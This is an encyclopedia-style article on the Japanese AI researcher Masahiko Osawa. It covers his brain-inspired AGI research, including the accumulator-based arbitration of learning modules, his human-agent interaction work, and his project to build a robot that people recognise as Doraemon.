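# Masahiko Osawa on general AI, the Doraemon project and AI's risks to society

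## Who is Masahiko Osawa, and what is he trying to build?

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦, born 1993) is a Japanese AI researcher at Nihon University in Tokyo who wants to build a real Doraemon, the robot cat of a long-running children's manga. As a student at Keio University he worked on brain-inspired artificial general intelligence and founded an association of young researchers around that idea. He now directs a research centre at Nihon University and works mainly on human-agent interaction, which treats people and robots as one system. He is easily confused with Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆), who works in the same field at Keio.

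### Doraemon, general intelligence and interaction

Fujiko F. Fujio's manga *Doraemon* began in the January 1970 issues of six magazines for young children and attracted little notice at first. Paperback volumes made it popular from 1974, a television series followed in 1979, and by 2022 there were 41 films. Almost anyone who grew up in Japan knows the premise. Nobita is a schoolboy who fails tests, loses fights and gives up easily. Doraemon, a robot from the twenty-second century, lives with him and looks after him, mostly using gadgets from a pocket on his belly. The gadgets tend to backfire. In *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like* (2025), an interview with tourism.jp, Osawa said he is always impressed that the story carries on despite its "less than stellar" endings. He wants to build something closer to a companion than to an infallible problem solver.

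He first pursued it through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks people can, rather than one narrow task. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher who shaped Osawa's early surroundings, considers the essential ability to be solving unfamiliar problems by flexibly combining knowledge gained from experience (*The whole brain architecture approach*, 2021). Nobody knows how to build such a system, and there are too many ways of combining computational mechanisms to search them all. The brain is one working example of general intelligence, so Yamakawa proposes searching only among designs that resemble it.

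That proposal is called whole brain architecture. Developers write a machine-learning module for each part of the brain, such as the neocortex, the hippocampus or the basal ganglia, and then connect the modules as the brain connects its parts. The plan rests on the hypothesis that machine-learning modules with well-defined functions can reproduce what the brain does if they are combined correctly. Yamakawa's (2017) lecture slides, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*, explained why the idea had become practical. Engineers had never managed to design by hand the non-verbal intelligence that infants acquire as they develop, but deep learning, which trains layered networks on large amounts of data, made it possible for machines to learn that kind of ability. The remaining job was to assemble the pieces.

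Keio University's *The Power of Imagination* (2025), a bulletin on Hirotaka Osawa's research, defines human-agent interaction (HAI) as the field that studies and designs interactions between humans and "social agents", which include robots and AI characters. Much of the field concerns how people come to treat a machine as a social partner. Masahiko Osawa compares the system HAI studies to Nobita and Doraemon taken together. He also thinks a robot needs less technical ability if people are willing to help it.

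### School, Keio and three years away from technology

Osawa cannot say why he settled on building Doraemon. In Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*, an alumni interview from early 2026, he explained that the wish dates from before primary school and that any reason he gave now would feel untrue. According to his mother, whose account he retold in AD STUDIES's *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* (2023), he said "Doraemon" at two and sang the theme song on his first karaoke outing at three. Adults laughed at the plan, so he stopped mentioning it and began to talk about it openly only in his fourth year of university, when he started doing research.

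Osawa became interested in technology at about the age of ten, when he took a summer robot class. He enjoyed building robots but steered them too badly to win the robot fights, so he decided that they should steer themselves. That led him to electronics and, when he reached its limits, to programming. At the technical high school attached to the Tokyo Institute of Technology, he began as the weakest student in his class. He was ashamed of his marks and had been avoiding his grandfather, whose sudden death pushed him to work harder. Friends started dividing up the exam preparation with him, and he finished first in information systems.

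Osawa has given differing accounts of why he chose Keio University. He told AD STUDIES that he had second thoughts about continuing to the Tokyo Institute of Technology and chose Keio in search of new encounters. In the Keio University interview, he said he had missed out on the internal recommendation for the institute, had not prepared for the general entrance examinations, and picked Keio almost by intuition.

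His accounts of what happened at Keio are more consistent. He went to karaoke with other new students and watched them get excited over songs he had never heard. He told AD STUDIES that he felt as if someone had dropped him into another world. Everyone loves Doraemon, and Doraemon fits in everywhere, so he began to worry about whether people would accept a Doraemon made by someone whose values were so far from theirs. He banned himself from science and technology for three years, until he had to join a laboratory. Apart from the classes his degree required, he spent his time on student clubs, volunteering with children and a job in a department store. He wanted to become a "normal" student and learn what other people cared about.

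The worry fits the definition of Doraemon he later gave in his 2020 book *Doraemon wo honki de tsukuru* ("Building Doraemon for Real"), under which a robot is a Doraemon if people accept it as one. Osawa told the karaoke story more than ten years after the event, when that definition was already in print, so hindsight may have shaped his account. The long break, however, appears in both interviews.

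He returned to technology in his fourth year, in a deep learning laboratory, and received his bachelor's degree in 2015. Michita Imai, a specialist in interactive AI, supervised him from the second year of his master's course until he completed his doctorate in 2020. In April 2020 Nihon University's Department of Information Science hired him as an assistant professor. He became director of the university's new Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society (RINGS) that December, and an associate professor in 2023. *Forbes Japan* put him on its "30 Under 30" list for 2022.

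### The Future Leaders group

During that fourth year Osawa also attended the Whole Brain Architecture Study Group, which Yamakawa led with Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. In the summer of 2014 Osawa and other young participants founded the Whole Brain Architecture Future Leaders (全脳アーキテクチャ若手の会), which the Keio University interview describes as independent of the study group. It attracted people from neuroscience, psychology and design as well as AI researchers, so students could meet specialists their own departments lacked. This was useful to Osawa because he had decided that AI alone would not produce a Doraemon.

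Osawa's interviews conflict on the order of events. According to the English text of the Keio University interview, talks at a campus AI symposium inspired him in the first year of his master's course, and he founded the group "later". The speakers included Yamakawa and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. That order cannot be right, because he began his master's course after graduating in 2015, and the profile beside the interview dates the group to the summer before he graduated. The Japanese original, Keio University's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), resolves the contradiction by placing the talks in his undergraduate years. But in AD STUDIES he again places a campus event with Yamakawa and Ishiguro at about the start of his master's course. He says there that the event, and a talk by Imai in particular, turned his attention to interaction, but he does not connect it with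 the group. The study group certainly came before the Future Leaders, since it supplied the founders. The symposium may have come before or after the group was founded, so the interviews do not establish that a talk led to its founding.

At least one profile, on tourism.jp, contains a larger mistake. It introduces Osawa as having "established Whole Brain Architecture, which has grown to 2,600 members". Whole brain architecture is a research approach, and the 2,600 members are those of the Future Leaders. Yamakawa says the approach formed gradually around 2014, and he has promoted it since 2015 through the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), the non-profit he chairs.

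WBAI dates from August 2015, a year after Osawa's own group, and he did not found it either. It runs seminars and hackathons, compiles teaching materials, develops software platforms for AI research and helps research communities communicate, according to Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016) in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*. It was still active in 2024, when Yamakawa, in *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, invited researchers to an online meeting about sharing standardised descriptions of the brain as design specifications for human-like AI.

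The Future Leaders had grown to about 2,500 members by 2023, according to AD STUDIES, and the 2025 profile gives 2,600. Both figures come from profiles published with interviews of Osawa, and neither profile explains who counts as a member, so the figures indicate reach better than activity. The Japanese profile describes the group as "among the largest in Japan" (日本最大級) for AI communities, but the English text on tourism.jp calls it "Japan's largest". Osawa also started a young researchers' group within the Japanese Cognitive Science Society and represented it until March 2020.

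### A plan that ends in 2044

Also in 2014, Osawa gave himself thirty years to build Doraemon. He divides the period into quarters and said in 2023 that he was in the second. If the quarters are equal, the first ended around 2021 and the second will end in 2029, which Osawa himself gives as the halfway point.

Osawa told AD STUDIES that what he calls the first ten years had produced a doctorate on artificial general intelligence, a research centre, a community of colleagues he trusts, a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot. He also said he was the only researcher in Japan with a degree in artificial general intelligence, though that depends on how the field is defined. He felt he had a rough outline of how to make a Doraemon. By 2026 he was telling Keio University that the project had moved faster than expected, though he did not say what he had expected. The posts, the degree and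 the centre are facts of his career, but his list doesn't show how much closer the definition and the prototype bring him to a Doraemon.

His aims for 2029 are to get results from what he calls the Community AI Project, which was new in 2023, and to have working conditions that let him concentrate on Doraemon. He also wants the second quarter to match the first. None of these aims specifies what a robot should be able to do by a given year, so the plan is hard to fail and hard for outsiders to check. It also leaves him free to change methods. He kept natural language out of his early research because he thought it would obscure the essence of intelligence, but he took up large language models once he had seen them work. He expects to adopt whatever useful technology appears over the next twenty years.

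Osawa treats 2044 as the deadline for completing the project, not as a forecast that a real Doraemon will exist by then. The Japanese interview uses 完了 (*kanryō*), the conclusion of an undertaking, for the project and 完成 (*kansei*), the finished state of a thing made, for Doraemon. Osawa argues that a finished Doraemon would be one that everybody in the world recognised, and each person has a different Doraemon in mind. He still intends to aim for it with all his effort. But he also wants the experts who contribute and the members of the public who support the project to find happiness in the making, which he thinks suits a character whom everyone loves.

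### RINGS and the move from rivalry to cooperation

RINGS grew out of Osawa's teaching. In his first year at Nihon University he worked individually with every student in his laboratory, and he says they all succeeded, each in their own direction. The faculty noticed, and this led to the centre. In the second year more students came, he kept to the same method, and he went into hospital twice in one month. He then spent a long time building procedures, until he realised that any procedure makes failures of the students who don't fit it. He had become a university teacher to get away from ranking people by test scores. He told AD STUDIES that his compromise is to systematise only some things, with capable colleagues running the daily work while he looks after anyone the system doesn't help.

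Until 2022 the work was divided among three teams. An interaction team made robots that seem to people to have a mind, an intelligence team wrote programs to read people's minds from their behaviour, and an implementation team supported the organisation so that the results could reach society. In 2023 three more researchers each took over a team, and Osawa moved to supporting all of them. Rank counts for little in the group. When a student lectured at a local-government event, for example, Osawa was due to assist. Students write their own objectives and the measures for judging them, then present their progress every quarter. New members first train at length in introducing themselves, because Osawa wants each to be an expert on themselves. He has written a second book on self-introduction.

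Many of the resulting projects have little to do with Doraemon. One student with poor eyesight wanted to listen to music while walking in unfamiliar places, where he normally had to listen to spoken directions. He built a white cane that guides its user by vibration alone, and it won second prize in a national student competition. When people ask Osawa whether RINGS is the place building Doraemon, he answers both yes and no. Its motto is that it takes a hundred people to achieve the dreams of a hundred people, and Doraemon is one of those dreams. Osawa told tourism.jp that he is a bit of a Doraemon himself, because when someone proposes an idea, he is the first to call it great and urge them on. He calls this role "followership".

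At first, by his own account in the same interview, he wanted to be the cleverest, to have the best technology and to build a Doraemon that would silence the people who had laughed. He now regards that wish to win as cover for having no research to show anyone. Once he could argue from results, he no longer needed to beat the doubters and began to want their help and their affection for the robot. It is less clear when he changed. In 2025 he said it happened over the previous ten years, but in the Keio University interview he describes giving up the idea of working alone earlier, when he met other students at Keio. Perhaps he learned early that he needed other people and only later stopped competing with them. The group he founded in 2014 is consistent with either account.

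Cooperation on this scale needs the public, and Osawa works hard to involve them. He runs a children's club called ドラえもんを本気でつくる子ども会, roughly "the children's club for building Doraemon for real", which continues the volunteering he did as an undergraduate. Newspapers and websites have covered his work, and he gives interviews to outlets well outside computer science, including a travel column and an advertising magazine. Companies have joined in too. When the chemicals group artience announced joint research with his laboratory in 2024, the laboratory commented that a world like Doraemon's requires both a personal agent close to each person and a society that tolerates such agents.

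## How did he try to reach general intelligence through the brain, and why did he change course?

Osawa took animals as the model for his early research. An animal's brain coordinates many specialised parts well enough to deal with situations the animal has never met. By the mid-2010s engineers also had specialised programs, for tasks such as recognising images or playing games, but no general method of making them work together. Osawa and the researchers around him thought engineers could copy the brain's method.

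Coordination matters because, as Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in *Understanding AGI* (2017), AGI should solve problems its designers had not anticipated. Designers cannot write a rule in advance for which module should handle an unforeseen problem, so the system has to select one while it runs.

Copying the brain proved harder than this argument makes it sound. In 2021 Yamakawa listed three obstacles that had become clear over several years: few people know both neuroscience and software development, there are too many findings about the whole brain for one designer to master, and it is difficult to decide how finely to describe the brain. He proposed that some people compile a standard description of the brain's circuits and others write software from it. Osawa's own projects were much smaller. He typically used one feature of one brain region to change an existing learning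 algorithm.

### Memory and the hippocampus

He began with the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In *Proposal of a Memory Model using Deep Learning* (2015), Osawa and Hagiwara modelled the path from the hippocampus to the neocortex. They used deep learning, which they thought resembled the neocortex in many ways, and combined it with an associative memory, a network that recalls a stored pattern from a related cue.

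A year later, in *Extended Models of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Focused on Structure of Hippocampus*, Osawa, Imai and Yamakawa (2016) built two details of the hippocampus's anatomy into restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks in which a layer of hidden units learns to represent the patterns in a layer of data. The first detail was that one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, produces new neurons. The second was that neurons in another part, CA3, send signals back to one another.

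The new neurons inspired a way to let a network grow. A designer normally fixes the number of hidden units before training. Osawa's method uses a small amount of data to estimate how many the network needs from changes in its error, and adds units during training. The feedback connections inspired a way to hold information over time. Osawa, Yamakawa and Imai stacked several layers of such a network to give an artificial agent a working memory, and the agent became much better at mazes that required one. They compared it only with other models built from restricted Boltzmann machines, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against other kinds of memory network. The conference programme from the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society listed their talk in the same session as talks on WBAI and on BriCA, a software platform for connecting brain-like modules.

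### How the accumulator chooses

Osawa's work on the prefrontal cortex dealt more directly with coordination. Some neurons there seem to act as accumulators, adding up evidence over time. Neuroscientists have used the same idea to model spontaneous movement as starting when a buildup of activity crosses a threshold. In *Arbitration of multiple learner and application of cognitive architecture using accumulator* (2016), Osawa, Ashihara and colleagues applied this idea to choosing among several learning programs. In 2017 Osawa, Ashihara, Seno, Imai and Kurihara presented the scheme as the Accumulator Based Arbitration Model, or ABAM.

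Suppose that several modules receive the same input and recommend different actions. A system that acts on every recommendation will do something at every moment, and much of it will be useless. With accumulators, the system can wait. It keeps a running total for each option and adds the modules' latest outputs at every step. Osawa and Imai (2017), in *Learning of Unpleasant Stimuli and Expressing Avoiding Behavior of Semi-Autonomous Telepresence Robot*, wrote the rule as

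A<sub>t</sub> = rA<sub>t−1</sub> + y<sub>t</sub>

Here A<sub>t</sub> is the total at time t, y<sub>t</sub> is the new evidence, and r is the share of the old total that carries over. When the total for an option passes a threshold, the system carries out that option and resets the total to zero so that it doesn't keep repeating the same action.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right, with r set to 0.3 and the threshold to 1.5, the values Osawa and Imai used. The inputs here are invented. At the first step the modules supply 0.9 for left and 1.2 for right, and neither reaches the threshold. At the second they supply 1.3 for left and 0.4 for right. The total for left is now 0.3 × 0.9 + 1.3 = 1.57, and the total for right is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.76, so the robot turns left, even though right was ahead at the first step. With a threshold of 1.0 it would have turned right at the first step, so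 a lower threshold makes the robot faster but less cautious. The value of r determines how quickly old evidence fades. At 0.3 it fades so fast that a constant input can never raise the total above the input divided by 0.7, and a steady signal below 1.05 would never trigger an action.

The rule doesn't depend on how the modules learned, because the accumulator needs only a number for each option. The options are the possible labels in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples, and the possible actions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

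### Results with images and robots

In *Proposal of Hierarchical Derepression Model using Prefrontal Accumulator Model*, Ashihara, Osawa and colleagues (2017) tested a layered version on both kinds of learning. The supervised test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. They trained three image-recognition networks on 50,000 of the images and kept the rest for testing. The system added up the first network's outputs and, if no category had reached the threshold, added those of the next network.

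All four accumulator versions did better than any single network. The best classified 79.11% of the test images correctly, against 76.13% for the best single network. But an ensemble that averaged the three networks' outputs reached 79.47%, and Ashihara and colleagues acknowledged that they could not claim an advantage over ensembles. Most of the gain therefore probably came from using three networks rather than from how their outputs were combined. An accumulator could save computation by stopping early on easy images, but the researchers reported only accuracy.

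Their reinforcement learning test was a penalty kick in a simulator. A small wheeled robot started at a random place within a fixed area and had ten seconds to get a ball into the goal. It could move forward or back, turn either way, or stay still. The reward rose from 0 to 1 as the ball approached the goal, scoring added another point, and running out of time subtracted one. They compared their layered system with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. After 13 hours of training, the DQN alone scored only from particular starting positions. The layered system scored more often after the same training time, though Ashihara and colleagues left measuring the difference for later work.

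Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. The layered system also contained a DQN, but it had two more modules that followed hand-written rules, one for staying still and one for reflexes. Those rules may have given it an advantage unrelated to how it chose among modules. A fairer test would compare it with a system that has the same rules but chooses among modules differently.

In *Hierarchical Multi Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Accumulator Based Arbitration Mode*, Takiguchi, Osawa and Imai (2018) avoided that difficulty by using DQNs as the modules. They arranged the DQNs in layers, and the outputs of a layer with more abstract goals guided the choice among modules in the layer below. The system solved a difficult maze that a simple DQN could not. This is better evidence that a hierarchy of learners can help, but a maze is still very different from the unforeseen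 problems Yamakawa had in mind.

Osawa and Imai used an accumulator in a telepresence robot, which lets someone see and hear a distant place. A person there held the robot by a handle, and its two microphones picked up sound as human ears would. In a preliminary study, eleven people watched recordings made with the robot. They found this sound more enjoyable and lifelike than ordinary sound, but more than half disliked hearing someone shout, blow into the microphones or put a finger in them.

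The researchers recorded two people making these noises, along with a reading from a short story as an example of inoffensive sound. They then trained a small network to rate how unpleasant a sound was and fed its ratings into an accumulator. When the total passed the threshold, the robot cut the sound to its operator, turned its screen about 30 degrees away and gave a falling beep, so the other person would notice the objection.

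Twelve people tried three versions of the robot: one that reacted automatically, one that the operator controlled, and one that did not react. They preferred both the automatic and manual versions to the one that did not react. The automatic version also did better than the manual one on two of three measures of discomfort, which surprised the researchers. Interviews suggested that this was because it sometimes cut the sound so early that operators never noticed the noise. The sample was small, and no version used the sound detector without an accumulator, so the study is better evidence for automatic avoidance than for this way of triggering it. The robot was also trained on general categories of noise before anyone used it, and Osawa and Imai left adapting it to each operator for future work.

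### A thesis about people as well as brains

That job became the subject of Osawa's doctorate. The National Diet Library lists the thesis under the English title *Mutual adaptation of human and agents towards artificial general intelligence* and dates it to March 2020. In the abstract, Osawa observed that AGI has no clear definition or list of required functions. He proposed to count an agent as AGI if people recognise it as having general intelligence. In his book, he also defined Doraemon by social recognition.

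This changes the engineering problem, because Yamakawa's definition concerns only what a system can do, while Osawa's also depends on the people who meet it, who may be generous or hard to impress. A system could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

The brain now had a narrower role in Osawa's work. He argued that most deep learning needed too much data and training time for a machine that has to adjust to the person in front of it. Animals learn quickly, and he looked for an explanation in cells of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. His thesis presents his growing network, working-memory model and accumulator as ways to make an agent adaptable. He reported that his telepresence robots adapted quickly to their operators. Much of the rest of the thesis concerns the opposite problem, how to design an agent so that people will adapt to it, and this led to his later robots.

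Chief examiner Imai and panel member Satoshi Kurihara had both worked with Osawa on the accumulator. The examiners credited him with designing and building mechanisms for mutual adaptation and showing that they were useful. They presented this as a contribution towards AGI, not as AGI itself. His degree is a doctorate in engineering, so his claim to be the only researcher in Japan with a degree in AGI rests on the subject of his thesis.

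### From programs to interaction

Osawa's interest in people began well before the thesis. As a fourth-year student, he at first believed that intelligence lay inside the computer or the robot. He told AD STUDIES that he had looked down on the human-agent interaction laboratory, where people seemed to be playing with toy-like robots that had nothing to do with intelligence. Imai's talk on interaction and intelligence then made him suspect that interaction was the essence of what he had been trying to program.

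Osawa argues that intelligence exists only together with an environment. A naked person in space or in the deep sea can't stay alive, and so stops being an intelligent system. A Japanese speaker with no English who travels abroad is still an intelligent system, but struggles to communicate. If intelligence were simply a program, it would be the same in all these places, because a program doesn't change with its surroundings.

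Space kills the person, so the example shows only that a mind needs certain conditions to work. A lamp needs electricity, but the power station isn't part of the lamp. Osawa also compares a living body with an abstract program, which is uneven. An unprotected computer would stop working in the deep sea too, and a person in a good spacesuit can still think.

The traveller is a stronger example. The traveller's brain works as well as before, but this person can get much less done because other people do not share the language. What someone can achieve by thinking therefore depends partly on who else is there. But Osawa himself says that the traveller still counts as an intelligent system, so at least some of the intelligence must be in the traveller.

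If a robot's main task is to get on with people, its designers have to study the robot and the people together, wherever intelligence is located. This weaker conclusion is enough to support Osawa's research. He partly treats interaction-based intelligence as a choice of goal himself, saying it is the kind he and his colleagues want to build, and that goal is reasonable for somebody building Doraemon.

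After making this choice, Osawa kept borrowing ideas from the brain but increasingly used them to help machines deal with people. The accumulator papers, which Imai co-authored, came after Imai's talk. The record of Osawa's doctoral research grant lists a paper on incremental learning alongside one in a social robotics journal.

### Language models and the brain route

He later changed his mind about language because of large language models. In the Japanese text of the Keio University interview, his early objection was to a Doraemon that used words only superficially. In the English text, large language models "capture something fundamental about intelligence", while the Japanese more strongly describes them as a technology that has captured its essence (知能の本質を捉えた技術).

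This is a little at odds with his argument about the environment. People can copy a language model from one computer to another, and much of its ability goes with it. But it learned from things people wrote, largely for one another, and most people use it by talking to it. Osawa doesn't think language models are enough. In the same interview he said that conventional deep learning still has difficulty producing a *kokoro*, a heart or mind, that everyone would accept as Doraemon's. He now wants a robot that connects with people through both *kokoro* and words.

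His recent experiments combine a language model with a model of the other person in a conversation. A Nihon University report on his research in the 2024 fiscal year describes two ways of doing this. LEC puts the language model inside the model of the person, and CEL does the reverse. The aim is to catch what people mean but leave unsaid, which Osawa considered language models weak at. He reported better performance for LEC and called the work a sign that dialogue of this kind may be possible.

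By late 2026 the most capable general systems are large language models and the agents built on them. These came from other developers, who have moved much closer to general intelligence by training general-purpose networks on enormous amounts of data rather than assembling modules according to a map of the brain. This weakens the practical case for whole brain architecture, since they got this far without using the brain to narrow their search. It also weakens the argument in Osawa's thesis that deep learning is too slow to adapt to a person, because a trained language model can adjust to its user within a conversation.

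Parts of the brain-inspired approach remain in use, and the success of language models does not show that it would fail. In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, Jang and Kim (2025) arbitrate among several reinforcement learners using a method modelled on the prefrontal cortex. They hope to stop a system from losing old skills as it learns new ones, a narrower goal than AGI. The full programme is harder to judge because there is still no complete system. In *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs*, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues describe a recent Japanese design in which a set of learned rules, corresponding to the prefrontal cortex, controls memory and the other components. They had checked that the individual components worked and expected to be able to combine them.

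## How does he propose to make a robot that people accept as Doraemon?

Osawa set out his plan in *Doraemon wo honki de tsukuru*, a book for general readers published in February 2020, shortly before he completed his doctorate. In it, he explains his research and how it grew out of a childhood wish, including the false starts.

At the time, he was working on a Mini-Dora, one of the tiny versions of Doraemon in the manga that talk in variations on "dora". According to the book's summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, he was working on it in earnest, using the latest AI and human-agent interaction research, and the book is about the future of people and robots. When AD STUDIES recommended the book in 2023, it highlighted his view of how people and AI relate.

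A Mini-Dora is a shrewd first goal. Nobody expects it to give advice or win an argument, so it doesn't need the broad competence of AGI. People also have to guess what it means, so they help make the conversation work.

### When is a robot a Doraemon?

In the AD STUDIES interview, Osawa described two ways to define Doraemon, each of which gives a builder a way to tell when the robot is finished. A definition by functional requirements lists everything the robot must do. Under a definition by social recognition, the robot is a Doraemon if everyone thinks it is one.

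He illustrated the problem with lists by asking on Twitter whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft. About 60% of respondents chose hard and 40% soft. A robot with a hard head would have contradicted the Doraemon that 40% had in mind. He argues that people of different generations and cultures have kept the character alive in many different images, and that no set of functions will match them all. He therefore chose social recognition and aims to make robots that people find increasingly convincing as Doraemon.

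The poll is weaker support than he suggests. People disagree about how hard the head is, but they may also think it matters very little, in which case a list of requirements could leave it out. Osawa still has to decide how hard to make a physical robot's head if he relies on social recognition, but he then judges the result by whether people accept the robot as Doraemon. Someone who always pictured a hard head can touch a soft one and still say "that's Doraemon". His definition leaves open how many people must agree, and how well they must know the robot first.

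Osawa thinks people already define some important things this way. Nobody identifies their friends by checking whether they send a message once a week and help when there is trouble. Two people are friends because they think they are. He then extends the idea to minds. When he asked his three-year-old daughter where her *kokoro* was, she pointed to her chest, but the body has no organ of that name, and nobody has proved that such a thing exists. People still feel sure that they and others have minds. Osawa suggests that perhaps having a mind means being recognised by everyone as having one.

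This argument works better for friendship than for minds. What two friends think of each other is part of their friendship, which could hardly exist if neither believed in it. A mind doesn't seem to depend on other people in the same way. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed has a mind even if everyone around her wrongly believes she is unconscious. Osawa could answer that she recognises it herself, but then other people's opinions don't determine whether she has a mind.

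Osawa says he is trying to build a robot with which people can feel a meeting of minds (心が通じ合うロボット), rather than a robot that has a mind. An engineer can pursue this goal without deciding what a mind is.

### Belief and make-believe

Even so, Osawa may not learn what he wants to know from people's acceptance, because they can treat a robot as having a mind without believing that it has one. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, notes that researchers often illustrate this with an experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which people attributed beliefs and desires to small moving geometric shapes without supposing that the shapes really had any. People could likewise show every outward sign of accepting a robot while thinking that it has no mind.

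Osawa's best reply is that recognition means sincere belief, so the behaviour of people who are only playing along wouldn't meet his definition. Datteri gives him some support by arguing that attributing a mental state to a robot already means holding beliefs about it, and that people with different views of how real the state is are attributing different sets of states. But he allows that some people may treat the robot's mind as part of a story, and that others may talk about its aims only because this helps them predict what it will do. A laboratory that wanted to apply Osawa's definition would therefore have to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do.

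Osawa also argues that people get along by supposing that they understand each other, even though they cannot see each other's minds to check. Anyone who refused to deal with others before knowing everything in their minds would have no social life. This is a fair answer to critics who demand proof that a robot has a mind, but it is less effective against those who ask only for evidence, because other people have bodies and brains like our own and a robot does not.

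### From a trash can to a robot that senses itself

Osawa divides the work into three steps. First, people come to sense a mind in the robot. Next, the robot copies the process they use to do this and uses it to sense minds in people. Finally, it applies that process to itself.

For the first step he points to a robot that Michio Okada built at Toyohashi University of Technology. It is a trash can that moves about looking for litter but has no arm or hand to pick it up. Okada (2022), in *“弱いロボット”だからできること* (roughly, "What weak robots can do"), explained that a robot arm would have required elaborate machinery, so his group decided to rely on children's hands instead. The group put the robot in an open space where children were playing. As it tottered around, the children wondered whether it was looking for litter, and they ended up collecting the litter for it. When a child puts something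 in, the robot makes a small bow.

Okada discovered this principle because he and his group knew little about robotics. Their early robots were clumsy, and children lost patience with them and began looking after them. He now leaves functions out on purpose. The children seem to enjoy helping, and the robot can collect litter with far less engineering.

It is less certain that people sense a mind in the robot. Osawa takes it as obvious that they do. Okada is more careful. He can't tell how far the children are acting for the robot's sake, and says they may simply be playing with something new. Weakness also doesn't suit every machine. When Okada suggested to an engineer at a car company that a self-driving system might admit to some weakness, the engineer rejected the idea at once, since car makers sell reassurance along with the car. Doraemon is an easier case, because his gadgets often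 go wrong and people love him anyway.

In the second step, researchers analyse how people process information when they sense a mind, then reverse the direction by writing a program that processes information about people in the same way. The laboratory's recent work on combining a language model with a model of the other speaker is part of this step.

After the second step, the robot can find minds in people but has no view about whether it has one itself. In the third step, it runs the program on its own behaviour and perhaps concludes that it has a mind too. Osawa points out that nobody has written a program called "mind" and put it in the robot at any stage. He presents the third step as a possibility and says his current ideas are the best he can manage until he finds a better model.

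Whether the third step succeeds depends almost entirely on his definition. The first step works because people readily sense a mind, even in a trash can. The second copies this tendency into a program. The program then judges a robot designed to trigger this response, so it would be surprising if it didn't find a mind. A sceptic will object that the robot has only repeated people's mistake about the trash can. Osawa can deny that they made a mistake, but only because universal recognition can't be wrong under his definition. For anyone who rejects that definition, the third step produces a robot that describes itself as having a mind, which doesn't settle whether it has one.

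### Dennett's stances and the smartphone

Osawa takes his account of what it means to sense a mind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting and interpreting how things behave. Osawa explained them to AD STUDIES using a smartphone as an example.

Someone who lets go of a phone expects it to fall because they treat it as an object that obeys the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. Someone who swipes the screen takes the design stance. They expect the next page to appear because they have learned the rules that the phone's makers gave it, and hardly anyone works this out from the flow of electrons in a semiconductor. When a friend rings, the owner forgets about the electrical signals and the software, and follows the conversation by thinking about what the friend means and wants. This is the intentional stance. According to Osawa, people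 sense a mind in something when they can predict and interpret it in this way.

That gives researchers something they can study without first settling what a mind is. For example, they can test whether people explain a robot's movements by its aims or by its rules.

The phone call is an awkward example, though, because the owner is interpreting the friend and has stopped noticing the phone. It shows how readily people take the intentional stance towards another person, even through a machine, whereas Osawa needs them to take it towards the machine itself. He also goes further than his source, Dennett, when he moves from a useful prediction to a real mind. In a passage that Datteri quotes, Dennett wrote that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing these to a system can explain and predict its behaviour.

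Osawa wants machines that people can read in this way because many people hold back when presented with a new AI technology. They have much less trouble with a new employee, whom they have also never met, because they assume the employee's mind is roughly like everyone else's and can start with "good morning". Osawa also describes grandparents who can't make sense of a smartphone but want to learn once a grandchild offers to practise with them. He would like the technology itself to make people want to learn, as the grandchild does, so that it is no longer mainly for people who know about technology.

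For this to help, people's guesses about the machine have to be roughly right. Okada gives the example of a passenger who can't understand what a self-driving car is trying to do when it suddenly slows down. If a robot seemed to have intentions but its behaviour didn't match them, its users might be better off with a manual.

### Talking in "do" and "ra"

Osawa's group has tested how much people can understand from a robot that doesn't speak a human language. Their experiments use shiritori, a Japanese word game in which each player says a word beginning with the last sound of the previous one. After *ringo* (apple), the next word has to start with *go*, and many players will say *gorira* (gorilla). If a robot then made only a vaguely gorilla-like noise, people might still understand what it meant.

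Kiyomaru, Osawa and Imai built a shiritori-playing robot on this principle while Osawa was at Keio, and described it in *Predictive Recognition-based Linguistic Communication Without Using Natural Language* (2017). They reasoned that people constantly use context to predict what others will say, and that shiritori makes this easier because its rules restrict the replies and many of the replies are familiar. They gave the robot the vocabulary of a kindergarten child and worked with voice actors to make its sounds expressive. Their experiment suggested that people can play the game with a partner that doesn't speak natural language. Shiritori is a favourable setting, though, because few conversations limit the next word so tightly.

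At Nihon University, Osawa and his colleagues studied where the understanding comes from. In *Effect of shiritori interaction on the guessing the meaning of the words*, Katsu, Nakajima and colleagues (2023) showed people video clips of an agent that expressed words by combining the sounds "do" and "ra". In the first of two experiments, participants guessed each word and rated their confidence. They learned the word's first letter and length either before or after watching the clip, and the timing did not seem to matter.

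The second experiment had three groups of participants. One group guessed the word assuming they were playing shiritori with the agent, another was told only its first letter, and the third received no such information. The shiritori group was more confident than the other two. Shiritori also reveals the first letter, so the letter alone can't explain why this group was more confident than the group that was told only the letter. Katsu and colleagues discuss the possibility that familiar pairs of words, like apple and gorilla, raised the shiritori group's confidence.

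The reported difference between the groups is in confidence, and people can be confident but wrong. Confidence still matters to Osawa because he thinks social life depends on people assuming that they understand each other. A Mini-Dora whose owner felt sure of its meaning might be good company even if the owner sometimes misunderstood it. But the experiment doesn't establish that anyone sensed a mind in the agent, since a person could guess its words with complete confidence while treating the task as a puzzle.

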